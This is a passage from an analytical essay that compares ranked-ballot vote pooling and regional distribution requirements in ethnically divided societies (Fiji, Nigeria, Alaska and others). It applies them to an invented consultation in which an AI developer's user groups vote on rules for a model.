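Horowitz replied in 2004 and 2006. His main objection was that the model makes voters too hard-line by assuming they rank all of their own group's candidates before any from another group. Fraenkel and Grofman (2007), in *The merits of Neo-Downsian modeling of the alternative vote*, answer that the model allows for both "severe" preferences, where a moderate voter ranks her own group's radicals second, and "mild" ones, where she ranks the other group's moderates second. The alternative vote tends to favour moderates if most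 preferences are mild and radicals if most are severe. They argue that Horowitz, by insisting that real voters are mild, has conceded that his theory depends on voters having mild preferences.

Fraenkel and Grofman also think Horowitz used to be less confident that voters would cross group lines. If he had expected them to do so readily, he would have had little reason to propose compulsory second preferences in 1991. Fraenkel and Grofman point out that compulsion can make lower preferences arbitrary, because people have to rank candidates they know or care little about.

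The evidence from Northern Ireland mostly supports the critics of vote pooling. In the two Assembly elections after the 1998 agreement, most transfers stayed within the unionist or nationalist bloc. Horowitz had cited local elections in 1985, when more transfers from the moderate nationalist SDLP seem to have gone to the Alliance Party than to Sinn Féin. But Alliance draws on both communities, so those voters were moving to the centre without supporting a unionist party.

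Horowitz also argued that voters would adapt. If moderate Indo-Fijians saw that the radical Fijian party was about to win, they could switch to the moderate Fijian party. Fraenkel and Grofman replied that this would make no difference in the case where radicals lead only among Fijians, but on their own figures it could. If 11 of the 30 moderate Indo-Fijian voters put the moderate Fijian party first, it would survive the second elimination by 31 votes to 29 and win by 60 to 40. Mild preferences could also change the result. If 11 of the 20 moderate Fijian voters ranked the moderate Indo-Fijian party second, the moderate Indo-Fijian party would win by 51 to 49.

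They are more convincing when they doubt that voters would behave this way. For their switch to make sense, those 11 Indo-Fijians would have to predict the order of elimination and then abandon a moderate party from their own group, even though it was ahead of the party they were helping. Such tactical voting is also possible under plurality and runoff systems, so it is weak evidence that the alternative vote is special.

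Horowitz answered that radical parties from opposing groups are unlikely to form a coalition in a severely divided society. He may be right, but Fraenkel and Grofman note that these parties can help each other without one. If each tells its supporters to rank the governing party last, those supporters' preferences will help the other parties, including the opposing radicals.

Horowitz denied ever saying that the alternative vote always produces moderate results. He had said that it was likely to, or generally did. Fraenkel and Grofman collected stronger statements from his earlier work, including the unqualified claim that the system "favors moderates". By 2006 he accepted that nobody could predict well when moderates would win, but he still advised divided countries to "follow the odds". He answered the critics again in an October 2007 article that begins by describing the alternative vote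 as a system that "tends to reward political moderation and compromise", according to Duke University's page listing his publications, *Donald L. Horowitz*.

Horowitz defends a tendency, which a few counterexamples cannot refute. But the tendency depends on mild preferences, so it is least useful in the countries that most need moderation, where voters are probably least willing to rank the other side's candidates. Fraenkel and Grofman suggest that the case for the alternative vote might hold for countries where people vote along ethnic lines but have never fought an ethnic war.

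### Lijphart's objection

Lijphart thinks Horowitz chose the wrong kind of electoral system. The alternative vote is majoritarian, meaning it gives each seat to whoever can assemble a majority rather than sharing seats in proportion to votes. It gives a minority some influence over which member of another group wins, while proportional representation would let the minority elect its own members.

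Lijphart also denies that parties need the alternative vote to make them compromise. Under proportional representation, usually no party has a majority, so parties that want power have to join a coalition and keep their partners happy to stay in it. Horowitz would call that a coalition of convenience, but Fraenkel and Grofman see little reason why a deal to swap preferences should commit anyone more firmly than a deal to form a government.

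Lijphart's historical evidence comes from runoff elections, in which the top two candidates face each other in a second round if nobody wins a majority in the first. He argues that runoffs give candidates roughly the same incentives as the alternative vote. In the invented consultation, a runoff between Rules 4 and 1 would also end 510 to 490. Runoffs were common in Western Europe until the early twentieth century, when most countries replaced them with proportional representation. The most ethnically mixed countries were among the first to switch. Lijphart admits that this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that minorities there were not satisfied by a system in which candidates needed a rival's voters in the second round.

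Horowitz claimed that the alternative vote distributes seats considerably more proportionally than plurality voting. Lijphart tested this with an index of the gap between parties' vote shares and seat shares, where a higher score means a less proportional result. For elections from 1945 to 1990, Australia's lower house, which uses the alternative vote, scored 8.9. Among plurality systems, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom scored between 10.5 and 11.3, but the United States scored 5.4. Fourteen countries with proportional representation averaged 2.8.

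Larger districts, which Horowitz suggested to mix the groups, make the problem worse. From 1919 to 1946, Australia elected its Senate by the alternative vote in statewide districts, usually with three seats per state at each election. Officials filled the first seat, then set the winner aside and counted all the ballots again for the next, so the same majority could win every seat. After adjusting for differences in state size, Lijphart found that the winning side averaged 52.6% of the final votes and 82.1% of the seats. Much of this gap was due to the small number of seats at stake, but he attributes part of it to the larger districts.

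If the developer wanted three of the four proposed rules instead of one, it could choose Rule 1 and then count the ballots again without it. Rule 2 would then win immediately with 510 votes. In a third count, without Rules 1 and 2, Rule 4 would beat Rule 3 by 560 to 440. The developer would adopt Rules 1, 2 and 4, the same rules that pass by majority approval, and C would again be left without its protection.

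In response to complaints about proportionality, Horowitz argues that first preferences are the wrong measure because the system is designed to count later ones. Lijphart had already considered this for the Senate, and found that using final votes and equalising the states reduced the average disproportionality score only from 31.4 to 29.4. In *The failure of the alternative vote as a tool for ethnic moderation*, Fraenkel and Grofman accuse Horowitz of wrongly blaming Fiji's extremely disproportional results mostly on unequal districts.

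Horowitz's better answer is that seats don't guarantee influence. When officials draw districts so that a minority can elect its own members, they also create other districts where candidates don't need minority votes. The minority may gain seats while the parliament as a whole becomes less responsive to it.

Group C would need a fairly large body to benefit from proportional representation. If the participants used the single transferable vote to choose three rules, the quota would be 251 votes and Rules 1, 2 and 4 would win again. If they instead elected a committee to write the rules, C's 140 votes would guarantee it a member only if the committee had at least seven seats. The other members could still outvote C's member on every rule.

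## Rules that require support to be spread across regions or groups

Under the alternative vote, the sponsors of Rule 4 could win by finding 11 more supporters inside group A. Under a distribution requirement, a winner needs both enough votes overall and a minimum share in a minimum number of regions or groups, so extra votes from one group can't make up for missing votes elsewhere. Horowitz favours both this design and ranked ballots because a politician who alarms people outside her own group should find it harder to win.

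### The presidential rules of Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia

Nigeria became independent in 1960 as a federation of three regions. Each region had a dominant ethnic group with its own party, and the parties competed hard for control of the central government. Two coups in 1966 led to a civil war that killed more than a million people (Trzciński 2017, *The Centripetal Spatial Vote Distribution Requirement in Presidential Elections*). The 1979 constitution therefore required presidential candidates to have support well beyond one region.

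Kenya's regime introduced a similar rule in 1992, partly to reduce the risk of ethnic conflict and partly because Western states were pressing for democracy, according to Dobrzeniecki's *Wymóg terytorialnego rozłożenia głosów w wyborach prezydenckich*. Indonesia adopted its rule in 2001. The ACE Project, a reference site on elections, traces that rule to Nigeria's example. Smaller groups in Indonesia feared the Javanese, who make up about 40% of the population and had dominated politics under the previous dictatorship.

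| Country | Votes needed overall | Spread needed | If nobody qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (1979, present form 1999) | The most votes, or a majority if there are only two candidates | 25% in at least two thirds of the states, with the capital, Abuja, counting as one | A second round between two candidates with the same spread rule, then a third that needs only a majority |
| Kenya (1992, present form 2010) | More than half | 25% in more than half of the 47 counties | A runoff between the top two, which the one with more votes wins |
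| Indonesia (2001) | More than half | 20% in more than half of the provinces | A runoff between the top two, which the one with more votes wins |

Kenya's original version required only the most votes nationally and 25% of the vote in five of the eight provinces. In Nigeria's second round, the leader faces whichever other candidate came first in the most states, who need not be the runner-up in votes. Nigeria also applies a spread test to governors, who must win 25% of the vote in two thirds of their state's local government areas, as CDD West Africa's *How Winners Emerge* explains.

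All three countries eventually drop the spread requirement, because the election has to produce a president. This matters most in Indonesia, where a candidate with 55% of the national vote, nearly all of it from Java, would fail in the first round but could then win the runoff with the same voters. If the majority stays united, the Indonesian rule does little more than force a second election. Nigeria's rule is a greater obstacle, since a candidate without the required spread has to go through two more rounds.

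### Two thirds of 19 states

Nigeria's rule caused a dispute the first time it was used, in August 1979. Shehu Shagari won 5,688,857 votes, about 772,000 more than Obafemi Awolowo, who came second, and he had at least 25% of the vote in 12 of the 19 states. Two thirds of 19 is 12⅔, and in Kano, his thirteenth-best state, he had only 19.94%.

The electoral commission declared him elected anyway. It reasoned that he needed a quarter of the votes in 12 states and a quarter of two thirds of the votes in a thirteenth. That second threshold is 16.7%, and he had more than that in Kano. Awolowo went to court, arguing that a state cannot be divided and that the law therefore meant 13 states.

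He also disputed the commission's arithmetic. Voters in Kano had cast 1,220,763 votes, so two thirds of the total was 813,842, and a quarter of that was about 203,460. The commission compared this figure with all 243,423 of Shagari's votes in Kano. If it had counted only two thirds of his votes as well, he would have had 162,282 and fallen short. Awolowo's expert witness, an engineering professor, added that there were 38,760 ways to choose two thirds of Kano's local government areas, and that checking them without a computer would take at least a year.

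The Supreme Court of Nigeria (1979) dismissed the appeal on 26 September, days before the army handed over power. The main judgment held that the military government knew it had created 19 states and would have asked for 13 if it had wanted that many. An earlier decree on companies required rounding to the nearest whole number when a third was not a whole number, but the electoral decree did not.

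Two judges disagreed with this reading. Justice Obaseki thought the law required 13 states, but still dismissed the appeal because Awolowo had not shown that the error changed the result. Justice Eso dissented. He pointed out that if the commission's method of calculating shares were right, one candidate must have won more than 100% of the vote in Kano. He thought that nobody had yet won and that the election should have gone to a vote by members of the federal and state legislatures, which was the fallback at the time.

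Eso's mathematical argument was stronger. The case also shows that even when a requirement looks precise, a court may end up choosing the president, or at least deciding whether the contest is over. Shagari was about 62,000 votes short of a quarter of the vote in Kano. But the requirement did measure a real difference in how widely the candidates' support was spread. Awolowo had 86% as many votes as Shagari nationally, yet he reached 25% in only six states.

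A similar argument followed the 2023 election, which Bola Tinubu won with 37% of the vote. His two main opponents argued that he was disqualified because he had less than 25% in Abuja, according to JURIST's *Nigeria Supreme Court upholds President Bola Ahmed Tinubu election victory* (2023). The constitution refers to two thirds of "all the States in the Federation and the Federal Capital Territory" (Nigerian Constitution, *Chapter 6. Part 1. Section 134. Election*), which they took to mean two thirds of the states and, separately, Abuja. Under that interpretation, voters in Abuja alone could have blocked any candidate.

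The Guardian Nigeria's *25% votes* reports that the court rejected it and treated Abuja as a 37th state. Two thirds of 37 is 24⅔, so the threshold was again not a whole number. Tinubu had won more than 25% of the vote in more than 25 states, so nobody had to decide what two thirds of a state means this time.

### Whether the requirement has changed an election

When Trzciński wrote in 2017, no leading candidate had ever lost the presidency because their support was not spread widely enough, and none has since. Indonesia's 2004 election went to a runoff only because no candidate won half of the national vote.

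Trzciński thinks this record of every winner meeting the requirement is a sign that the rule works, perhaps because parties choose moderate candidates who can meet it. As evidence, he notes that Nigerian presidential candidates have always chosen a running mate from a different ethnic group, and customarily one of a different religion. But the record would look the same if the requirement were too easy to matter, since a candidate popular enough to lead a national election will often have 25% of the vote in most places without trying. Tinubu, a Muslim, chose another Muslim as his running mate in 2023 and won, so the rule does not seem to force religious balance on a ticket.

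The evidence on conflict is no clearer, and Trzciński admits there is no convincing proof that the requirement reduces it. Ethnic conflict in Nigeria and Indonesia was less intense in the early twenty-first century than in the twentieth, but both countries had also adopted several other power-sharing institutions. Most of Nigeria's elections before 2015 were of doubtful honesty, so their results are a poor guide to what voters wanted. Conflict became worse in Kenya, where the requirement was in force when a disputed presidential election in December 2007 led to ethnic violence that killed more than 1,000 people.

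Kenya's rule may also have helped the people who wrote it. In 1992 President Daniel arap Moi won with about 36% of the vote against a divided opposition, and he was the only candidate to reach 25% in five provinces. His main rivals had large followings, but in fewer places. A spread rule favours whoever already has a national organisation, which in a former one-party state is usually the ruling party.

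Nigeria will use its rule again on 16 January 2027 (Suleiman 2026, *2027*). Under this rule, no fixed number of votes guarantees victory (Ajayi 2026, *Why getting most votes is not enough to become Nigeria's president*). Seyi Makinde, the governor of Oyo State, wants to add a requirement that the winner receive more than half of the national vote. He expects this to push parties into alliances across ethnic, religious and regional lines (Daniel and Jannamike 2026, *2027*). Kenya and Indonesia already require both a majority and support spread across regions.

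His proposal addresses a real gap, since a candidate can have the required spread while most of the country votes for somebody else. But even with a higher national threshold, the spread would not have to include everyone. A Nigerian candidate can fall below 25% in 12 of the 37 units and still qualify. Most Igbo, who are about 18% of the population and fought the civil war to secede, live in the five south-eastern states. A candidate could ignore all five, fall short in seven other units, and still meet the requirement.

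Trzciński also asks whether it is democratic to keep the candidate with the most votes out of office. He answers that a society shows it accepts the requirement by having it in its constitution, and that some established democracies have unelected heads of state. The first point is weak in Nigeria, where military governments issued both constitutions. A more persuasive argument is that the requirement treats all candidates alike and names no ethnic group. Bosnian Jews cannot sit in the chamber that holds their country's group veto, whereas a Nigerian's vote counts toward the 25% in her state whichever of the country's roughly 250 ethnic groups she belongs to.

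### Spread rules for parties, and Reilly's index

Some countries also require political parties to be organized across regions. Nigeria's constitution requires a party's executive committee to include people from at least two thirds of the states, and forbids party names and symbols with ethnic or religious connotations. Indonesia's 2017 election law lets a party contest national elections only if it has branches in every province and in three quarters of the regencies and cities within each. These rules aim to prevent parties based on a single region or ethnic group, like those of Nigeria in the 1960s.

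Critics complain that these rules shut out small minorities while barely affecting large groups. A party for Papuans, who live at one end of an archipelago more than 5,000 kilometres long, can't easily maintain offices at the other end. A party led mainly by Javanese can do this much more easily, because many Javanese have moved to other islands. Indonesia made an exception for Aceh, agreeing to allow local parties there as part of the 2005 peace settlement with separatists. Since ending a war required this exception, the rule was probably excluding people who badly wanted their own party.

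Defenders of party spread rules can reply that a minority gains more from influence inside a large party than from a small party that always loses. Horowitz and Lijphart disagree in much the same way over whether minorities need seats of their own. But a party spread rule, unlike a presidential one, takes away a minority's freedom to organise as it likes.

Reilly includes cross-regional party rules among the cases in his index of centripetal systems. He argues that voting across ethnic lines is more common, in both institutional design and practice, than some critics of centripetalism believe. The index's standard is how much politicians depend on votes from outside their own group, and spread rules vary greatly by that standard. Nigeria's presidential rule creates quite a lot of dependence, because no ethnic group has more than about 29% of the population or is large enough in two thirds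 of the states to supply the required votes alone. Indonesia's rule creates less, because the runoff removes the spread requirement. A rule about party branches creates the least, because a party can open an office in a province without winning any votes there.

A developer could copy the party rules by accepting only proposals with sponsors from several groups. Rule 3, which protects C's sacred figures, would probably get onto the ballot, since 224 members of A and 135 of B approve it. But a proposal that mattered to C might not get onto the ballot if the other groups didn't understand it.

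### The requirement on the four proposed rules

Suppose the developer adopts a rule only if a majority of all 1,000 participants approve it and, in at least two of the three groups, at least 25% of members approve it. A stricter version requires at least 25% approval in all three groups.

| Proposed rule | Approval overall | Groups where at least 25% approve | Two groups required | All three required |
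|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: jokes about any religion | 72.1% | A, B | passes | fails |
| Rule 2: neutral description | 65.0% | A, B, C | passes | passes |
| Rule 3: no depiction of C's sacred figures | 49.2% | A, B, C | fails | fails |
| Rule 4: A's moral view first | 60.5% | A | fails | fails |

The two-group version blocks Rule 4, which majority approval would have passed. It also gives the sponsors a better reason to compromise than the alternative vote did, because more votes from A would not help them. They need either 30 more approvals in B or 7 more in C. Approvals from the smallest group are the easiest to collect, so the sponsors might well offer C something, such as a line telling the model to mention C's moral view too, and they could then go on ignoring B.

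Rule 1 passes with support from A and B, although 95% of C do not approve it. C, like the Igbo in a Nigerian election, can be left out of the winning coalition. The sponsors of Rule 1 already have the two groups they need, so they gain nothing from exempting C's sacred figures from jokes.

If the developer requires 25% approval in every group, Rule 1 fails because it is 28 approvals short in C. All four results are then the same as under the group veto, because requiring support from every group still gives each group a veto, but with a lower approval threshold. The lower threshold matters in closer cases. If a proposal needs a majority in C, 70 of C's 140 members can stop it by withholding approval. If it needs only 25%, stopping it takes 106. This still protects C against rules like Rule 1, but makes it harder for a bare majority of C to block a rule that many of its members like.

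Rule 3 fails under both versions, even though at least 40% of every group approve it, because it lacks an overall majority. That is the only requirement it fails. A developer that dropped the majority requirement and kept the spread requirement would adopt Rule 3 against the wishes of most of group A and most of group B.

The results also depend on how the developer draws the groups. If it split A into four groups of 140 with the same opinions, there would be six groups, and a Nigerian-style two-thirds requirement would mean four of them. Rule 4 would then pass with A's support alone. Using regions instead of religions could be worse for C. If every region had the same mix of A, B and C, Rule 1 would have 72.1% approval in each region and Rule 4 would have 60.5%, so both would pass even if the developer required 25% in every region. Regional requirements protect minorities concentrated in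 particular regions, but an AI model's users who share a religion may live anywhere.

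## What happened where vote pooling was tried

Few ethnically divided countries have elected politicians with ranked ballots, so the evidence on vote pooling comes from a handful of places, and some of it comes from elections under related systems. Researchers also define success differently. Most ask whether moderates won, some whether members of minorities won, and only a few whether governments then treated minorities better. One kind of success doesn't guarantee the others. A moderate from the largest group may win with a minority's second preferences and then do little for that minority. Even when a minority elects one of its own members, the other legislators may outvote her.

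### Papua New Guinea

Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages, and many voters are more loyal to a clan than to any party. Under Australian rule, it held elections by the alternative vote in 1964, 1968 and 1972. Voters could rank as many or as few candidates as they liked. At independence in 1975 it changed to plurality voting, which it used in every general election from 1977 to 2002. General elections have used ranked ballots again since 2007, but voters must now rank exactly three candidates.

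Reilly considers this history strong evidence for vote pooling. Few clans could win a district alone, so under the alternative vote a candidate could gain by visiting other clans and asking for their second preferences. Some candidates even campaigned together. Plurality voting eliminated second preferences, and a candidate could gain more by keeping rival clans away from the polls. The number of candidates grew, and by 2002 many members of parliament held their seats with less than a fifth of the vote. That year, violence and disorder caused voting to fail in six districts in the Southern Highlands.

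The timing fits Reilly's account, but much besides the voting system changed with independence. Australian officials had run the first three elections, and members of the colonial assembly had little power. After 1975 members had influence over public money, which made seats more worth fighting for. Guns also later spread through the highlands.

The return of ranked ballots was a second test, and the results were mixed. The 2007 election was calmer than the 2002 election, but the government had also sent far more police and soldiers to the highlands. The 2017 and 2022 elections were violent again, and dozens of people died in 2022.

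Papua New Guinea also provides little evidence about moderates in Horowitz's sense, since its candidates don't line up between two ethnic extremes. The evidence is mostly about how candidates campaign and how broad the winner's support is. Every group in the country is also a minority, so each needs support from others, whereas Group C in the invented consultation faces a group with 56% of the participants, which doesn't need Group C's support.

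### Fiji

Fiji fits the theory more closely. In the 1990s just over half of Fiji's people were indigenous Fijians and about 44% were Indo-Fijians. Sitiveni Rabuka, who had led two coups in 1987 in the name of indigenous Fijians, later negotiated the 1997 constitution with Jai Ram Reddy, the leader of the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party (NFP). Their parties then agreed to exchange preferences at the 1999 election, as Horowitz would have hoped.

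Both parties lost badly. Rabuka's party won about 20% of first preferences but only eight of the 71 seats, and the NFP won about 15% and no seats. The Fiji Labour Party, also mainly Indo-Fijian, won a majority of seats with about a third of first preferences. It had made its own deals with indigenous Fijian parties, including one that wanted Fiji to become a Christian state, and it put the NFP at or near the bottom of its rankings.

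| Election | Fiji Labour Party | Largest indigenous Fijian party in votes | NFP | Others | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 37 | 8 | 0 | 26 | Coup in May 2000 |
| 2001 | 27 | 32 | 1 | 11 | A government without Labour |
| 2006 | 31 | 36 | 0 | 4 | Coup in December 2006 |

More than nine in ten voters in Fiji ticked a single party on the ballot paper and so adopted the ranking that party had registered in advance, instead of writing their own. The transfers therefore reflect bargains between party leaders and are weak evidence of how ordinary voters felt about the other group.

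Labour's leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became Fiji's first Indo-Fijian prime minister. A year later, gunmen led by George Speight held him and other members of his government hostage for 56 days, and he never became prime minister again. A new indigenous Fijian party under Laisenia Qarase came first in the 2001 election and governed with a smaller party that had put Speight into parliament while he was in prison. By 2006, Qarase's party had about four fifths of the indigenous Fijian vote, and Labour had a similar share of the Indo-Fijian vote. The army overthrew Qarase that December. The 2013 constitution replaced the alternative vote with proportional representation in a single national district.

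Critics of the alternative vote regard Fiji as its clearest failure. The two parties that had compromised on the constitution were the first to suffer. Under proportional representation, the National Federation Party's votes in 1999 would have won it about ten seats, and moderate parties as a whole would have done better in both 1999 and 2001.

Defenders can reply that Fiji never gave vote pooling a proper trial. In 46 of the 71 seats, only members of one ethnic category could vote, so parties could exchange votes between indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians in just the other 25. The commission that recommended the alternative vote had wanted 45 open seats. Labour's winning alliance in 1999 also included indigenous Fijian parties, so some pooling did occur. And it's hard to blame the voting system for the 2006 coup, which followed a quarrel between Qarase and the army, partly over a possible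 amnesty for people involved in the 2000 coup.

These are good reasons not to expect much from the reform, but they do not explain why the parties that had already compromised did so badly under it, or why their rivals gained by making deals without them.

Fiji also shows that winning office can do little to protect a minority. The 1997 constitution reserved 19 seats for Indo-Fijians, and an Indo-Fijian was prime minister for a year. But after 2001, Qarase's government expanded programmes that favoured indigenous Fijians, and Indo-Fijian members of parliament could not stop the expansion.

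### Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland

Since 1982 Sri Lankans have been able to rank up to three candidates for president. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate all but the top two candidates at once and transfer the others' ballots. In principle, this should lead candidates from the Sinhalese majority to seek second preferences from Tamils and Muslims.

In each of Sri Lanka's first eight presidential elections, the winner had a majority of first preferences, so vote pooling through lower preferences was never tested. Minority votes still mattered sometimes. In 2015 Maithripala Sirisena won narrowly with strong Tamil and Muslim support. But in 2019 Gotabaya Rajapaksa won 52% of the vote with very little support from either minority. The majority threshold gave Sinhalese candidates a reason to court minorities only when Sinhalese voters were divided.

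Sri Lanka counted second and third preferences in a presidential election for the first time in 2024, after Anura Kumara Dissanayake led Sajith Premadasa by 42% to 33% on first preferences. About 3.3 million ballots had gone to other candidates, but only some 273,000 of these, roughly 8%, also ranked either finalist, and Dissanayake won easily. More than 40 years after ranked voting was introduced, most voters whose candidate was eliminated still had not used the rankings in a way that could affect the result.

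In Northern Ireland, where most transfers stay within one bloc, the original moderate parties lost ground under the single transferable vote. In 1998 the more moderate party in each bloc, the Ulster Unionists and the SDLP, won 52 of the Assembly's 108 seats between them. In 2022, under the same system, they won 17 of 90, while Sinn Féin and the DUP won 52.

Two developments support a more hopeful reading. First, Sinn Féin and the DUP became more moderate as they grew. By 2007 Sinn Féin had accepted the police, and the DUP had agreed to govern with Sinn Féin, which might count as success for the incentives even though the original moderates lost. Second, the Alliance Party rose from six seats to 17. The foreword to *The 2016 Northern Ireland Assembly Election*, a report for the Electoral Reform Society by Coakley, Garry and colleagues (2017), had already welcomed the growth of cross-community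 parties. But both big parties also had to accept compulsory power-sharing if they wanted office, so it's hard to tell how much of their moderation came from the voting system.

### The comparison of seven divided societies

In *The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting*, Coakley and Fraenkel compared these four cases with Estonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). They looked at how ballots transferred and how parties' vote shares compared with their seats. Around 2000, events in Northern Ireland, Fiji and Papua New Guinea had encouraged claims that ranked ballots could help bring moderate, multi-ethnic government to divided countries. With 16 more years of data, they found little support for these claims.

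Reilly (2018) reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Centripetalism and electoral moderation in established democracies*, partly by including different countries. Reilly argues that the debate has neglected ethnically diverse but stable democracies, and finds support for the theory in Australia's history and in local reforms in the United States. Both conclusions could be right, because ranked ballots may encourage moderation where politics is already fairly calm but do little where ethnic loyalty decides nearly every vote. This pattern would fit Fraenkel and Grofman's model.

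### Mayors in five evenly split towns

Bochsler (2020), in *Four ways to avoid centripetal effects*, examined what politicians do when they need votes from another group. The study covered 15 mayoral contests in five towns in Romania, Serbia and what is now North Macedonia. Each town had two groups of roughly equal size, and neither had a secure majority. Twelve of the contests were direct elections with a runoff, and local assemblies chose the mayor in the other three. Bochsler found no reason to think that the alternative vote would have worked differently from a runoff in these elections.

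Conditions looked good for vote pooling. Moderate parties usually had more votes than the stronger group's radicals in council elections held under proportional representation, and radicals never dominated the first round of a mayoral election. Moderates won ten of the 15 contests, but Bochsler found only two direct elections in which a moderate won with votes from across the ethnic divide.

The clearer of the two cases was in Prijepolje, a Serbian town divided between Serbs and Bosniaks. In 2004 the Serbian vote split among several candidates, so two Bosniaks reached the runoff. Turnout fell from 47.9% to 31.6%, probably because many Serbs stayed home. But enough other Serbs seem to have voted for the more moderate Bosniak to give him a large victory. He then formed a local government that included Serbian parties.

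Parties in the other towns mostly found ways to win without appealing to the other group. The most common way was to unite behind one candidate and get more of their own people to vote. In Târgu Mureş, in Romania, a moderate Romanian beat a more hardline Hungarian in 2000. Bochsler found no evidence that Hungarians voted for the winner, even though a moderate's victory is what the theory predicts. Turnout rose from 57% to 67% between the rounds, and the winner's vote increased considerably.

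Some groups also brought in voters from abroad. Hungarians in Târgu Mureş arranged cheap or free buses from Hungary, and Albanian organisations chartered flights from Switzerland for an election in Kičevo, Macedonia. An AI developer that let anyone join a consultation would face the same problem, because a group that can recruit more participants has less need to persuade others.

Radicals sometimes helped each other too. In Kičevo in 2009 the radical Albanian party ran no candidate, probably because of a secret deal with radical Macedonians. Results from individual polling stations suggest that many of its supporters abstained and a minority voted for the Macedonian nationalist, who won in the first round. Horowitz had dismissed an alliance of opposing radicals as unlikely in a severely divided society. But the Albanian party was then in a national coalition with the main Macedonian nationalist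 party, so it had reasons to cooperate beyond local elections.

In the Macedonian town of Struga, Macedonian and Albanian parties competed for the support of a small minority, the Torbeši, who are Muslim like most Albanians there but speak Macedonian. In 2009 the Macedonian parties quietly supported a Torbeši businessman, Fijat Canoski, against the town's hardline Albanian mayor. Canoski narrowly lost, and some local people alleged irregularities. By 2013 the Torbeši leaders had moved to the Albanian side and no longer had a candidate of their own. The divided electorate made this small group valuable to both sides, as group C would hope to be. But it also led politicians to fight over Torbeši identity, which caused tension in a community with many Albanian relatives by marriage.

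### Australia and US cities

In *Alaska's New Electoral System*, Reilly, Lublin and Wright (2023) report that Australian parties have long exchanged preferences and built coalitions on these exchanges. But Australia is a poor test of ethnic vote pooling because its districts, as Bochsler points out, are not mixed enough.

The American evidence is mostly about political parties. Reilly and his co-authors argue that party loyalty in the United States is now so strong that it resembles an ethnic identity. They cite research in San Francisco, Minneapolis and St Paul that found some joint campaigns and more civility than in comparable plurality elections. Other research in the San Francisco Bay Area suggests that ranked ballots may confuse some minority voters but also encourage more women and minority candidates to run.

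### Alaska

Alaska is the most closely studied American case. Its voters approved a new system in 2020 and first used it in 2022. All candidates compete in one primary, whatever their party, and the top four go on to a general election with ranked ballots.

Reilly and colleagues judge the first year largely a success. Their research received funding from Unite America, a group that campaigns for open primaries. Two of the winners adapted especially well. Mary Peltola, a Democrat running for the US House of Representatives, avoided attacking her Republican opponents and asked their supporters to rank her second. Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican senator, endorsed Peltola, who endorsed her in return, although they were running for different seats.

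But candidates didn't have to campaign this way. In a special election for the House that August, the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich attacked each other more than they attacked Peltola. Begich finished third with 28.5% of first choices, behind Peltola with 40.2% and Palin with 31.3%. Only half of Begich's voters ranked Palin next, more than a quarter ranked Peltola next, and Peltola won.

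*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) found from the ballot records that a majority of voters preferred Begich to Peltola and a majority preferred him to Palin. He lost because he had the fewest first choices. Fraenkel and Grofman had identified this weakness in theory, although here the winner was a centrist from the other party.

It is also unclear how much the rankings contributed. In all four statewide contests in 2022, the candidate who led on first choices won, so a plurality count of the same ballots would have produced the same winners. Murkowski probably benefited more from the new primary, because under the old system she might well have lost the Republican nomination to a challenger endorsed by Donald Trump. *Electoral Innovation and the Alaska System* (Sinclair, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) treats the election as a test of this protection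 for moderates. The rankings did matter in some races for the state legislature. Cathy Giessel, a moderate Republican, had about as many first choices as her conservative rival and won on second choices from a Democrat's supporters.

Wright, Reilly and Lublin (2025), in *Assessing Alaska's Top-4 Primary and Ranked Choice Voting Electoral Reform*, compared elections before and after the reform, surveyed candidates' positions and examined the coalitions that legislators formed. More extremists ran after the reform, but the winners were more likely to be centrists willing to work with the other party. Wright and colleagues also think the reform made policy more moderate. This is the best evidence so far that the top-four primary and ranked ballot together help moderates. But it comes from one legislature, elected once under the new rules, and both changes were introduced at the same time, so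 their effects are hard to separate. Cross-party government also predated the reform, since a coalition of Democrats, independents and Republicans controlled the state House from 2018 to 2022.

Later elections show that the system doesn't always favour one party. Sightline (2026), a research organisation that supports the reform, notes that a Republican won the House seat in 2024. In November 2026 a Democrat won the governorship with a majority of first choices. Voters also rejected a second attempt at repeal, by 53.52% to 46.48% in the count of 13 November (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). The previous attempt had failed narrowly (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). The system is now somewhat more secure, but its popularity doesn't show that it has a moderating effect.

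### Simulated elections

Because there are so few real elections to study, some researchers simulate them. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extended a study by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz that was pessimistic about ranked ballots. Both teams used a large American survey to place voters on a line from left to right, picked a few of these voters at random as candidates, and simulated 100,000 elections for each state. They compared the alternative vote with Condorcet methods, which elect the candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head, if there is one.

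When every voter ranks every candidate, the alternative vote elects people further from the middle voter than Condorcet methods do. In a polarised version of Alaska with four candidates, its winners were on average 0.132 from the middle voter on a line of length 1, compared with 0.097 for the Condorcet winners.

Real voters often rank only one candidate. When McCune and colleagues added this habit to their simulations, along with abstention and uncertainty about where candidates stand, the difference between the methods mostly disappeared. This happened in large part because Condorcet methods began to elect less moderate candidates, which makes the result less encouraging. In Alaska the gap shrank by only about a third. The simulated candidates also never change their positions, a limitation that also applies to the parties in Fraenkel and Grofman's model.

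### Minority members and minority policy

The evidence that ranked ballots help minority candidates win is weaker. FairVote's *What to expect in Alaska's primary on August 18* reports that since the reform, Alaska has elected its most racially diverse legislature and its first Alaska Native member of Congress, Peltola. But FairVote campaigns for ranked ballots, and the timing alone does not show that they caused these results. The old rules would probably have made Palin the Republican nominee, and Peltola beat Palin in the final count, so Peltola might have won under the old rules too.

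Peltola's victory shows that a minority candidate can win a statewide election. Alaska Natives are almost 20% of the state's population, and 60% of Alaskans are non-Hispanic white. But a representative who depends on voters outside her own group can lose the seat when they switch to another candidate, as Peltola did in 2024, whereas a reserved seat would have stayed with Alaska Natives.

The evidence on policy is weaker still. Sightline reports that members of the legislature's minority caucus joined the majority in 2025 to override a veto and secure more money for schools, and helped pass an election reform bill in 2026. These are good examples of cooperation between parties, but they provide little evidence about whether an ethnic or religious minority can win something most other people oppose, or stop something most other people want.

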